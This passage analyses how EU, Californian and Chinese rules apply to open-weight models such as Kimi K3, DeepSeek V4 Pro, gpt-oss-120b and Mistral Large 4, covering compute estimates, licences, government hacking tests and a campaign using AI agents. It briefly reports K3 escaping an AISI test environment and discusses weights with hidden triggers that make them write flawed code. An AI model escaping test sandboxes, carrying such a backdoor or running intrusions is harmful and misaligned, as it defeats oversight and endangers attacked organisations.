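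Taken literally, the glossary also limits which open models count, because it defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. An open model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore not lift the duty for A, even if it were clearly better, unless the Commission had designated it as a systemic-risk model. Several strong Chinese models fall below the compute threshold for systemic risk on Epoch AI's estimates. The literal reading makes little sense, because a thief does not care how much compute a free alternative took to train, but it would keep the duty in place more often.

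Finally, the clause doesn't require the stronger model to have been released lawfully. If thieves posted a leading closed model online, every weaker model would become exempt. A single theft could therefore reduce the security that the Code requires across the industry, although the lost protection would again matter mainly for preventing sabotage and protecting the networks that hold newer models.

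The exemption applies to a commitment in the voluntary Code and does not change Article 55, so the AI Office could still ask whether an exempt company's security was adequate. Companies that have not signed the Code cannot rely on the exemption directly, but they could use the same reasoning to argue that a weaker model needs less protection.

### Why the duties do not limit publication

Security duties protect a developer's decision to withhold a model, but they do not require it to withhold one. The recital's "unauthorised releases" include an employee uploading the weights without permission, but not a company choosing to publish them. A large developer could protect its weights against the best state hackers and publish them the next day without breaching SB 53's security requirement.

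RAND also separates securing weights from deciding whether to publish them. Its report excludes models that are already public because securing individual copies of them has no value. It says the decision to publish should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access. Any legal limit on publication therefore has to come from rules other than security duties, such as the Code's requirement that a signatory find a model's risks acceptable before release.

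The security duties affect whether the other rules can work, because the European Commission cannot keep a dangerous model off the market if its weights leaked during testing.

The duties probably make the most difference for developers that plan to publish their weights. A company that sells access to a closed model already has a strong commercial reason to prevent theft, but a developer that plans to publish loses much less if the weights leak a few weeks early. It therefore has less reason to pay for level 3 security during the tests that might lead it not to publish.

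## Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen tested against the three sets of rules

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Training it probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models but a fifth of California's threshold for frontier models. China's draft export controls would cover a model like K3 regardless of its training compute, because it has 2.8 trillion parameters and the draft's limit is 2 trillion.

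Alibaba's largest open Qwen model gets the same results as K3, but by a smaller margin. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has too few parameters to reach China's size threshold and is so close to the EU threshold that a few per cent more training determines which duties DeepSeek has.

### Kimi K3's release and licence

Moonshot offered K3 as an online service from 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. In its announcement, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI says K3 is the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 896 blocks of weights and uses 16 of them for each token. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the download is 1.56 terabytes. Holding the weights in memory takes nine AI chips with 192 gigabytes each, so few people can run K3 themselves, although anyone can download it.

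The licence on Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3*, is free and lets people use, change, share and sell copies of the model. The main restriction applies to companies that sell access to AI models. If such a company and its affiliates earned more than $20 million over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 for any commercial purpose. A large cloud provider would need an agreement even to put K3 in its own shopping app, while a retailer of the same size that doesn't sell access to models would not. Any company can use K3 internally without an agreement.

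Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must also display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. According to Willison, the July 2025 licence for Moonshot's earlier K2 model added only this display rule to a standard permissive licence.

K2's licence terms were probably compatible with the EU's open-source exemption, because the European Commission accepts licences that require users to credit the developer. K3's terms are not compatible, because the Commission does not accept licences that require a separate commercial agreement for certain uses. The newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million limit "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models earns more than that. Moonshot can therefore bargain with nearly every company that wants to host K3, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's condition that the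 developer must not make money from access to the model.

Without the exemption, Moonshot must document K3 for the authorities, inform companies that build on it and appoint a representative in the EU, even if K3's compute is below the systemic-risk threshold. Only the duties to assess and reduce K3's dangers depend on the compute estimate.

### How much compute the models took

ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest Chinese models as a group, but does not link it specifically to K3. A rough calculation for K3 gives a similar figure. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use, two to predict the next token and four to work out how to correct the weights. Multiplying six by the number of weights in use and the number of training tokens gives the approximate compute.

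K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time, according to Moonshot AI. If Moonshot trained it on 33 trillion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, training would have taken about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That token count is close to the 36 trillion or so implied by Epoch's estimate for Alibaba's older Qwen3-235B-A22B. K3 would exceed the EU threshold if it was trained on more than 16 trillion tokens, and California's if it was trained on more than 160 trillion.

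*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, lists 1.6 trillion parameters for V4 Pro, of which the model uses 49 billion at a time, and 33 trillion training tokens. The last two figures put the main training run at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 97% of the EU threshold of 10^25. The run would stay just below the threshold even if DeepSeek rounded both figures down.

But the EU also counts the training that follows the main run. DeepSeek trained separate versions of V4 to specialise in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, then trained a single model to reproduce all their skills. The specialists' training probably counts too, because they build on the same main run. This later training would need only 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 3% of the main run, to take V4 Pro over the threshold. It probably used at least that much, though DeepSeek could argue that the specialists are separate models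 whose compute doesn't count towards V4 Pro's total.

Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B appears to be the largest Qwen model with published weights, since its name follows the pattern Alibaba uses for downloadable models. It uses 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion weights for each token. If it was trained on 33 trillion tokens, training would have taken about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

| | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
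|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.8 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
| Parameters in use at a time | 104 billion | 49 billion | 95 billion |
| Estimated compute of the main training run | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Half to double that estimate | 1.0 to 4.1 × 10^25 | 0.5 to 1.9 × 10^25 | 0.9 to 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Developer's yearly revenue | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Over $100 billion for the Alibaba group |
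| EU AI Act | Probably a systemic-risk model | On the line, probably above it after later training | Probably a systemic-risk model |
| California's SB 53 | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| China's filing rules | Cover public services, not the weights | Same | Same |
| China's draft export controls, for a new model of this kind | Licence, because of its size | Licence only if it ranks in a world top ten | Licence, because of its size |

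The developers' revenue doesn't affect these results, because SB 53 considers it only for companies that have passed 10^26 FLOP. It would matter for a later model above that threshold. Alibaba would have all the duties of a large frontier developer as soon as it started such a training run, whereas Moonshot might have few duties beyond a transparency report. DeepSeek's founder also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose revenue would count too if he controls both companies.

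Chinese developers could make much larger models without reaching California's threshold. If a 10-trillion-parameter model used the same share of its weights for each token as the Qwen model, training it on 33 trillion tokens would take about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The model would be five times the size at which China's draft starts to apply, but its developer would have no duties under SB 53.

### If an estimate is wrong by a factor of two

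An error of this size is normal when a developer publishes too little to calculate from. In those cases, Epoch AI has inferred a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose true compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP against a true figure of 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave more than four times the true figure. DeepSeek-V2 is an efficient mixture of experts, like all three models here, so benchmark scores may overstate the training compute of such models.

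Epoch's figures for Chinese models have also shifted. Its mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP put GLM-4-Plus, from the company now called Z.ai, at 3.6 × 10^25. That is well above the 2 × 10^25 that ChinaTalk gave in October 2026 for the largest Chinese models. Epoch had marked the GLM figure as low-precision and has probably revised it.

For K3 and the Qwen model, the main uncertainty is the amount of training text. If Moonshot used half as much as assumed, K3 would be almost exactly at the EU threshold. If Alibaba did, the Qwen model would fall slightly below it, and Alibaba would no longer have to assess the model's risks unless the Commission designated it. Doubling the estimates would not change the rules that apply to either model, because 4 × 10^25 FLOP is still far below California's threshold.

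V4 Pro's classification is the most sensitive to an error in the estimate, even though DeepSeek has published the most about this model. It would clearly be a systemic-risk model if the true figure were double the estimate, but well below the threshold if it were half. If it is below the threshold and V4's licence is as permissive as that of DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek would need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, plus the general duty to cooperate with the authorities.

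The Californian result would change only if K3's compute were almost five times the estimate, and no plausible error is that large. China's size limit doesn't depend on such an estimate, because anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters.

The EU threshold can also miss capable models by a wide margin. V4 Flash, the smaller model that DeepSeek published with V4 Pro, uses 13 billion weights at a time and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the threshold. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, when it reasons at length it does about as well on reasoning tests as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, two leading closed models from late 2025. These are DeepSeek's own tests, and the company acknowledges that V4 Flash has less factual knowledge and does worse on the hardest agent tasks.

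### What each regime could have done about K3

Moonshot should have notified the Commission about K3 within two weeks of knowing that the model's training would pass 10^25 FLOP, probably months before July. There appears to be no public record of Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba notifying the AI Office of a model, and none of the three appears to have signed the Code of Practice. Article 52(6) of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, so its classification of K3 should eventually be public.

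The AI Act's duties already applied to K3 when Moonshot published the weights, but the Commission's enforcement powers began six days later, on 2 August. The regulation that allows interim orders came into force on 10 August. The Commission therefore could not have ordered Moonshot to delay the release, but it can now question the company about its risk assessment, order changes to its online service and fine it.

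California's law did not apply to the release. In China, Moonshot could publish the weights without a filing, and the draft export controls did not exist yet. If they take effect unchanged, they will not cover K3, because its weights are already public.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a better test of the Chinese rules. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, almost three weeks after China began to require registration. If K3.1 Pro is as large as K3, it is on the list of technologies that companies must register before export, and on the stricter reading Moonshot had to register before uploading it. It is not publicly known whether Moonshot did.

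It is also unclear how the draft would apply to K3, whose licence makes most cloud companies sign a contract. The ministry has offered automatic licences for open-sourcing but has not said whether a release on those terms would qualify. The outcome could depend on when foreign cloud companies get the weights. If Moonshot published a new model before signing contracts with them, it could argue that the weights were already public technology. If it gave them the weights a week early so that they could prepare, it would probably need an ordinary licence for each company.

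V4 Pro would fall below China's size limit, but a model like it might still be covered by ranking in a world top ten. The draft counts specialised abilities, and DeepSeek claims that V4 Pro beats Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests of very long documents. Size alone may soon be enough to cover DeepSeek's models. ChinaTalk counts only four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters since mid-2024, but DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai all have models near or above 1 trillion, and it expects their next releases to exceed 2 trillion.

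### The British and American tests of K3

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing bodies, jointly tested K3's hacking ability. CAISI (2026) published the preliminary results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out, and updated them on 12 August. UK AISI had planned its usual tests for after the release, so the joint assessment was the only official evidence about K3's abilities while Moonshot could still have withheld the weights.

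The testers used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, to measure whether K3 could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The benchmark contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. Each flaw has a series of milestones, from crashing the program to running the model's own code on the victim's machine. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open models. But K3 never reached the final milestone, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

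The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 out of 10 for the best two |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 out of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |

CAISI concludes that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one in some respects. It had no defenders, K3 faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route that worked.

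K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the most they could do, but the public versions keep them on. A criminal with public access might therefore get more help from K3 than from an American model, even though K3 came out well behind in the comparison.

Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the testers could run only a few evaluations. Their overall cyber score for K3 comes from ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the scores for other models. The published results do not cover how K3 performs after someone retrains it for hacking.

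Researchers also said that K3's escape from an AISI test environment showed a lack of security controls, as Ding and Anderson report.

If Moonshot disputes K3's classification as a systemic-risk model in the EU, it could cite the assessment, in which two government institutes found K3 "significantly below" the leading models in hacking. DeepSeek could make a similar argument, since its own technical report puts V4 Pro about three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning. The Commission would have a good reply in K3's case, because the assessment covers only one kind of danger and shows that K3 can complete a network attack without human help and that its safeguards do not prevent this.

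The results suggest that K3 would avoid China's proposed ban on AI that attacks important systems, although the draft's performance levels are unclear. Webster cites the assessment when explaining why hacking risks have not yet led Beijing to restrict open releases.

### Attackers who used DeepSeek models

The hacking campaign that CrowdStrike described in October 2026 ran mainly on a DeepSeek model. In it, a China-linked group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and 19 American organisations in fields such as defence, nuclear energy and finance, according to the National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026).

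The group used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that connects a language model to hacking software. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, ARTEX lets the model run commands on a computer, keeps a shared record of what the model discovers, and splits an attack into tasks for several agents. A human operator directed the agents in Mandarin, in one case telling them to find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's protection installed.

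The main gain was speed. Adam Meyers, a senior CrowdStrike executive, said a person hacking by hand types up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. CrowdStrike observed about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October by the time of its report.

CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. It also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets were compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), but this figure includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence. The larger figure is less certain but gives a better idea of how far the campaign may have reached.

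The campaign was part of a wider pattern. In August, the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 said Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. TeamT5 had obtained hackers' scripts and logs. One group used DeepSeek to write attack code, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. The researchers could not always identify the model, so the increase in attacks cannot be attributed to DeepSeek alone.

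### Whether openness made the difference

Reports on the Vapor Panda campaign do not establish whether the group ran downloaded weights or paid for DeepSeek's API. DeepSeek could have noticed the activity and closed the group's accounts only if the group used the API, where the roughly 1.4 billion input tokens used in a single break-in would have been hard to miss. If the group did use the API, it relied on DeepSeek's weak safeguards, and the publication of the weights made little difference.

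There is evidence that attackers would still be able to operate without open-weight models. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can also connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Vapor Panda used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. The Straits Times reports that Chinese groups have also used ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Code. In one case, a company that sells hacking software asked ChatGPT for help decrypting messages it had taken from a victim's computer.

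Open weights still seem to make such attacks easier. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said hackers want Western models but find their safeguards much harder to get around. They choose DeepSeek because it is fairly capable, cheap to run and easy to adapt, and has weak safeguards. Adapting the model depends largely on having the weights. Publishing them probably also lowers the price, because other companies can host the model and compete with DeepSeek.

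By August, TeamT5's researchers had not recorded an attack that used K3, although its weights are public and they considered it more capable than DeepSeek's models. They thought it was too expensive for hackers to run. Cost will deter hackers less as hardware gets cheaper and developers fit K3's abilities into smaller models.

ARTEX's developer withdrew the original code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate, including a paid edition called ARTEX Pro. Copies of DeepSeek's weights would also keep circulating if DeepSeek withdrew them.

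The EU's rules might have required DeepSeek to report the attack, because the attackers broke into a telecommunications company in Belgium and providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents involving their models. If the group used V4 Pro, whether DeepSeek had to report would depend on whether V4 Pro's later training added that last 3% of compute. DeepSeek could hardly claim it didn't know about the incident after CrowdStrike published its findings.

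California's law would not have applied, because DeepSeek's models are below its threshold. China's draft export controls would not have helped either if the group works from inside China, since using a Chinese model there involves no export. China's rules on public AI services require providers to act against users who break the law, so they could have required DeepSeek to cut off attackers who used its own service. But Meyers described Vapor Panda as a state-backed group, and Chinese regulators would have little reason to enforce that duty against hackers working for their own government.

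## Open-weight releases by OpenAI, Mistral and Meta

European and Californian authorities can enforce their rules more easily against OpenAI, Mistral and Meta than against Moonshot or DeepSeek. OpenAI and Meta are based in California, Mistral is based in Paris, and all three do business across the EU. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Meta released the small model Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and the much larger Muse Spark Open two months later. Mistral published Mistral Large 4 at the end of October 2026.

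None of these companies needed permission to publish model weights. OpenAI ran the most demanding safety test of the three, although no law required it. Mistral chose a licence that does not qualify for the EU's open-source exemption. There is little evidence that EU or Californian law changed any decision to publish, though EU rules probably affected the terms on which Meta released some earlier models.

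### Which Western developers signed the Code

Most of the large Western companies that publish weights signed the EU's Code of Practice in summer 2025. OpenAI, Mistral, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon signed all of it. xAI, which has published the weights of some older Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta does not appear to have changed its position since.

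A signature means less for small open models, because the Safety and Security chapter doesn't cover them.

### How close the models come to the compute thresholds

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is probably below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI says that training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the run used no more than about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The true figure is probably much lower, because chips don't work at full speed during training. However, the EU also counts the compute a developer uses to generate private training data, which OpenAI's figure may leave out.

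Mistral and Meta do not appear to have published comparable figures, so the EU classification of their models is unknown. The table shows roughly how much training text would take each model over the thresholds, using the same estimate as for Kimi K3, six operations per token for each weight in use.

| Model | Weights in use for each token | Training text needed to pass the EU threshold | Training text needed to pass California's threshold |
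|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | About 52 billion | 32 trillion tokens | 320 trillion tokens |
| Muse Spark Open | 42 billion | 40 trillion tokens | 400 trillion tokens |
| Muse Glimmer | About 30 billion | 56 trillion tokens | 560 trillion tokens |

DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens. If the other models were trained on the same number, Mistral Large 4 would be almost exactly at the EU threshold, Muse Spark Open 17% below it and Muse Glimmer about 40% below. Subsequent reinforcement learning could push the first two over. All three are probably far below California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

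### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it to do harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this retraining "malicious fine-tuning". OpenAI trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to web browsing, and in hacking, using capture-the-flag challenges (exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text).

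Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below "High" in both fields. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3. They found that it might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models but did not substantially advance them.

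OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" in biology and chemistry or in hacking, even when retrained with the company's own technology. The result is limited but strong, since few attackers could retrain a model as skilfully as OpenAI. The company did not release the retrained versions.

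A "High" rating would probably have stopped the release, because OpenAI's policy requires strong safeguards before it releases a model with that rating, and its filters and account bans don't work on downloaded weights.

This design measures what the model can do once the safeguards are gone, so it avoids the main weakness of testing a model only as shipped, though the test still has weaknesses.

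OpenAI defined "High", rated the model it used for comparison, ran the tests on its own model and made the decision, though it said at launch that outside experts had reviewed the method. An outside body with access to the weights and a similar budget could have checked the result before release, but nobody was required to give one that access.

The result also dates from summer 2025 and covers only two fields. Retraining methods and the software that lets a model use tools over long tasks have improved since then, so the estimate may now be too low.

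The comparison with other open models is the most contestable part. OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b on most biology tests, but this means gpt-oss-120b was clearly ahead on some. Once released, gpt-oss-120b also became part of the baseline for the next developer to publish an open model.

OpenAI was not required to run this test. gpt-oss-120b is available under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, so if the model is below the systemic-risk threshold, EU rules require little more from OpenAI than a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. SB 53 did not exist yet, and it would not require a transparency report if OpenAI published the same model today, because training took less than a tenth of the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model. OpenAI could also skip the test for a successor of the same size without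 breaking either law.

The release date suggests that OpenAI was not trying to avoid the EU's rules. In July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release to allow more safety tests, so the model missed the cutoff for the two-year grace period by three days.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. It put them on Hugging Face on 29 October, according to *Mistral Large 4*, a report by the Austrian news site news.at. The model has about a trillion parameters. For each step it uses four of its 128 blocks of weights plus one that is always active. It handles text and images. All the examples in Mistral's instructions run it on eight graphics processors, so most individuals could not run it, but many companies could.

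The licence modifies the permissive MIT licence. People may retrain the model and use it commercially, but they need a separate commercial licence from Mistral to offer it to others as a service. The European Commission does not accept such terms as open source, so Mistral has to keep technical documentation for the AI Office and give information about the model to companies that build on it, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model.

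Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* announced the release of the company's previous flagship, Mistral Large 3, under Apache 2.0. By changing the licence, Mistral took on duties from which a permissive licence would have exempted it, at least below the systemic-risk threshold. These duties probably added little work, because a company in Paris doesn't need an EU representative and a firm that sells to large businesses has to write much of the documentation anyway. In return, Mistral can charge the cloud companies that host its model. Moonshot made a similar trade with Kimi K3, which suggests that these developers value control over hosting more than the exemption.

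It is unknown whether Mistral Large 4 is a systemic-risk model. news.at could not find the classification in the company's documents. Mistral had enough computing power to pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold, because it trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips would reach the threshold in a little over three months.

Mistral's silence is weak evidence either way, because the Code's signatories send their risk reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. If the model is above the threshold, it should eventually appear on the Commission's public list.

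The public documents cover hacking in the most detail. Mistral reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, which it says is the highest rate measured among open models. It also acknowledges that the model could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted the safeguards in response. Selected partners, including the security company Orange Cyberdefense, get a specialised version. According to Mistral, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is testing open and closed models to understand their hacking abilities.

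All of the test results come from Mistral. A refusal rate is also a poor measure of safety for a model whose weights are public. At a rate of 96.6%, the model still answers about one malicious request in 30, and attackers who run it themselves can keep rephrasing a request. Mistral's figure therefore measures protection against casual misuse. A worst-case test like OpenAI's would have been more informative about determined attackers.

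If Mistral Large 4 is a systemic-risk model, its staged release gave the AI Office time that a same-day release would not have. Offering the API placed the model on the EU market, so Mistral's safety report was due on 6 October. If the AI Office let Mistral send an interim report first, the full version was due 15 business days later, on 27 October, two days before Mistral released the weights. The Office could then have read the full report while the weights were still private. But Mistral had already promised to publish them, and two days is very little time to find a fault in a safety assessment and act on it.

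There is no evidence that the law caused the delay. Moonshot also sold access to K3 for 11 days before it published the weights, and it does not appear to have signed the Code. Releasing an API first gives a developer some weeks of sales without competition from other hosts, and users report faults that it can fix before it publishes the weights. SB 53 almost certainly imposed no duties on the release.

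### Muse Glimmer

Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026 (The Indian Express, *Meta launches Muse Glimmer*, 2026). It has 29.6 billion parameters and handles images as well as text. Meta trained it partly on the outputs of its larger Muse Spark model, which was closed at the time, and compressed it to less than 20 gigabytes so that it runs on a single consumer graphics card. Cost would not deter hackers from using a model like this one, as it may have with Kimi K3.

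Meta released Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which anyone may use. Llama 4's licence had excluded developers in the EU from its multimodal models. When Meta held back a multimodal Llama model from the EU in 2024, it blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. The exclusion is the clearest sign that EU law has affected any of these companies' open releases, although it changed who could legally use the weights, not whether Meta published them.

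If Muse Glimmer is below the systemic-risk threshold, as the rough check suggests, EU rules require Meta to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, a model card on Hugging Face, describes the training data in one sentence as public data, data from third parties and information from Meta's own products and services. That would hardly count as the "sufficiently detailed" summary the EU requires, so Meta needs a separate one. SB 53 requires no transparency report for a model this far below its threshold.

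The card also contains a short safety assessment. Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework did not require one, because Muse Glimmer is generally less capable than Muse Spark and so falls outside the framework's definition of "Frontier AI". Meta says it assessed the model anyway out of prudence and rated it "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological risk, hacking and loss of control. It inferred the hacking and loss-of-control ratings from the fact that Muse Spark 1.0, a broadly stronger model, had received the same ones.

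Meta did test the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry, and compared it with two open models of similar size and with Kimi K3.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical problems in virology (VCT) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| Questions about laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |
| Knowledge related to chemical weapons (WMDP) | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |

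Meta concludes that Muse Glimmer is "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release". This is reasonable as a claim about marginal risk, because K3's weights had already been public for two weeks and K3 scored higher on every test. On laboratory procedures, however, Muse Glimmer came within two points of K3, which has almost 95 times as many parameters. A rule based on size or compute would miss a small model that nearly matches a very large one in particular areas of dangerous knowledge.

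The inferred rating for hacking is less convincing. The card reports no results for Muse Glimmer after hostile retraining, the case OpenAI's test was designed to measure. Training a model that is weaker overall for a single task can make it better at that task than a larger model. Muse Glimmer's modest general ability makes a serious error in the rating unlikely, but inferring a rating this way would be riskier for a larger model.

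### Muse Spark's move from closed to partly open

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the original model's remaining risks acceptable for deployment within Meta AI, an assistant that the company controls. Meta could not simply reuse that judgement to release the model for download.

Meta published weights from the Muse Spark line on 15 October 2026. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Meta gave the model extra safety training because people can modify open weights, and said it had passed release criteria derived from its scaling framework. The extra training mainly helps people who use the model unaltered. The release criteria matter more if they cover what the model could do without that training.

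SB 53 may now make Meta's framework enforceable. If any of the company's models passed 10^26 operations, Meta is a large frontier developer and has to follow the framework it publishes. Meta had already published an earlier version in February 2025, before the law existed. The framework's scope limits what the state could enforce. If it treats models weaker than Muse Spark as outside "Frontier AI", Meta could publish such a model without following the framework's procedures and still comply with it.

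Muse Spark Open was already behind Meta's best models when it came out. Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 at the beginning of September and would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). It then launched the more advanced Muse Wonder, which it wants to keep proprietary. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI laboratory, gave security and performance as the reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

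Constantin connects Meta's hesitation over version 1.3 to the AI Act, whose open-source exemption stops at the systemic-risk threshold. The exemption alone is a poor explanation, because keeping a model closed doesn't reduce the paperwork above that threshold. Keeping it closed does make the duty to reduce risk much easier to meet, which could have influenced Meta, but Wang's reported reasons don't include the law.

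Meta's public complaint about the law concerns training data. When Muse Glimmer came out, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that American laboratories faced many data restrictions that foreign ones did not, The Indian Express reported. He wanted American policy to reduce that burden so that American open models could lead. Such rules can make an open model weaker or more expensive to train, but they don't stop a developer from publishing it.

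## Proposals to license, restrict or ban open weights

In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, suggested that the United States opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). In July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, he accused the company of large-scale distillation, or training its model on the answers of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were an option, as Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. Moonshot denies the accusation.

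The dispute revived several proposals that go further than the current rules in the EU, California and China. The United States could block Chinese models or control the export of American weights. Governments could also require a licence for models above some level of danger, or make developers release them in stages. None appears to have become US law by early December 2026.

### Keeping Chinese models out of the United States

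The broadest form of ban would stop anyone in the United States from using Chinese AI. In 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed prohibiting imports of AI technology from China. In July 2026 officials floated an emergency declaration that would restrict commercial transactions involving Chinese models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. The White House reportedly favoured bans on specific models over a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, which cites the New York Times.

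The best-developed case for limits comes from a joint report of 20 November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. The committees' chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment. Small and rural carriers kept buying that equipment after a House committee warned about it in 2012, because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. The report finds that American companies already use Chinese models widely, that much of this use is hard to track, and that the models may behave differently in ways ordinary tests miss.

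The comparison with Huawei only partly holds. Network equipment usually depends on its maker for updates, while downloaded weights can run on a computer with no connection to China. But weights, like network equipment, can contain hidden behaviour. If a developer trained a model to write flawed code whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase, every copy would do so, and nobody can yet inspect weights well enough to rule this out. That is a good reason to keep such a model out of a power grid's control systems, but a weaker reason to stop a shop from using it to answer customers.

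The chairmen recommend prohibiting Chinese models in government systems and federal contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to pay for them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Federal civilian agencies already exclude DeepSeek.

| Measure | Who backs or has discussed it | Position in late 2026 |
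|---|---|---|
| Ban in federal systems and high-risk infrastructure | Chairmen of the two House committees | Recommendation |
| Sanctions, or the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies | Bessent | Not used against Chinese AI companies over distillation |
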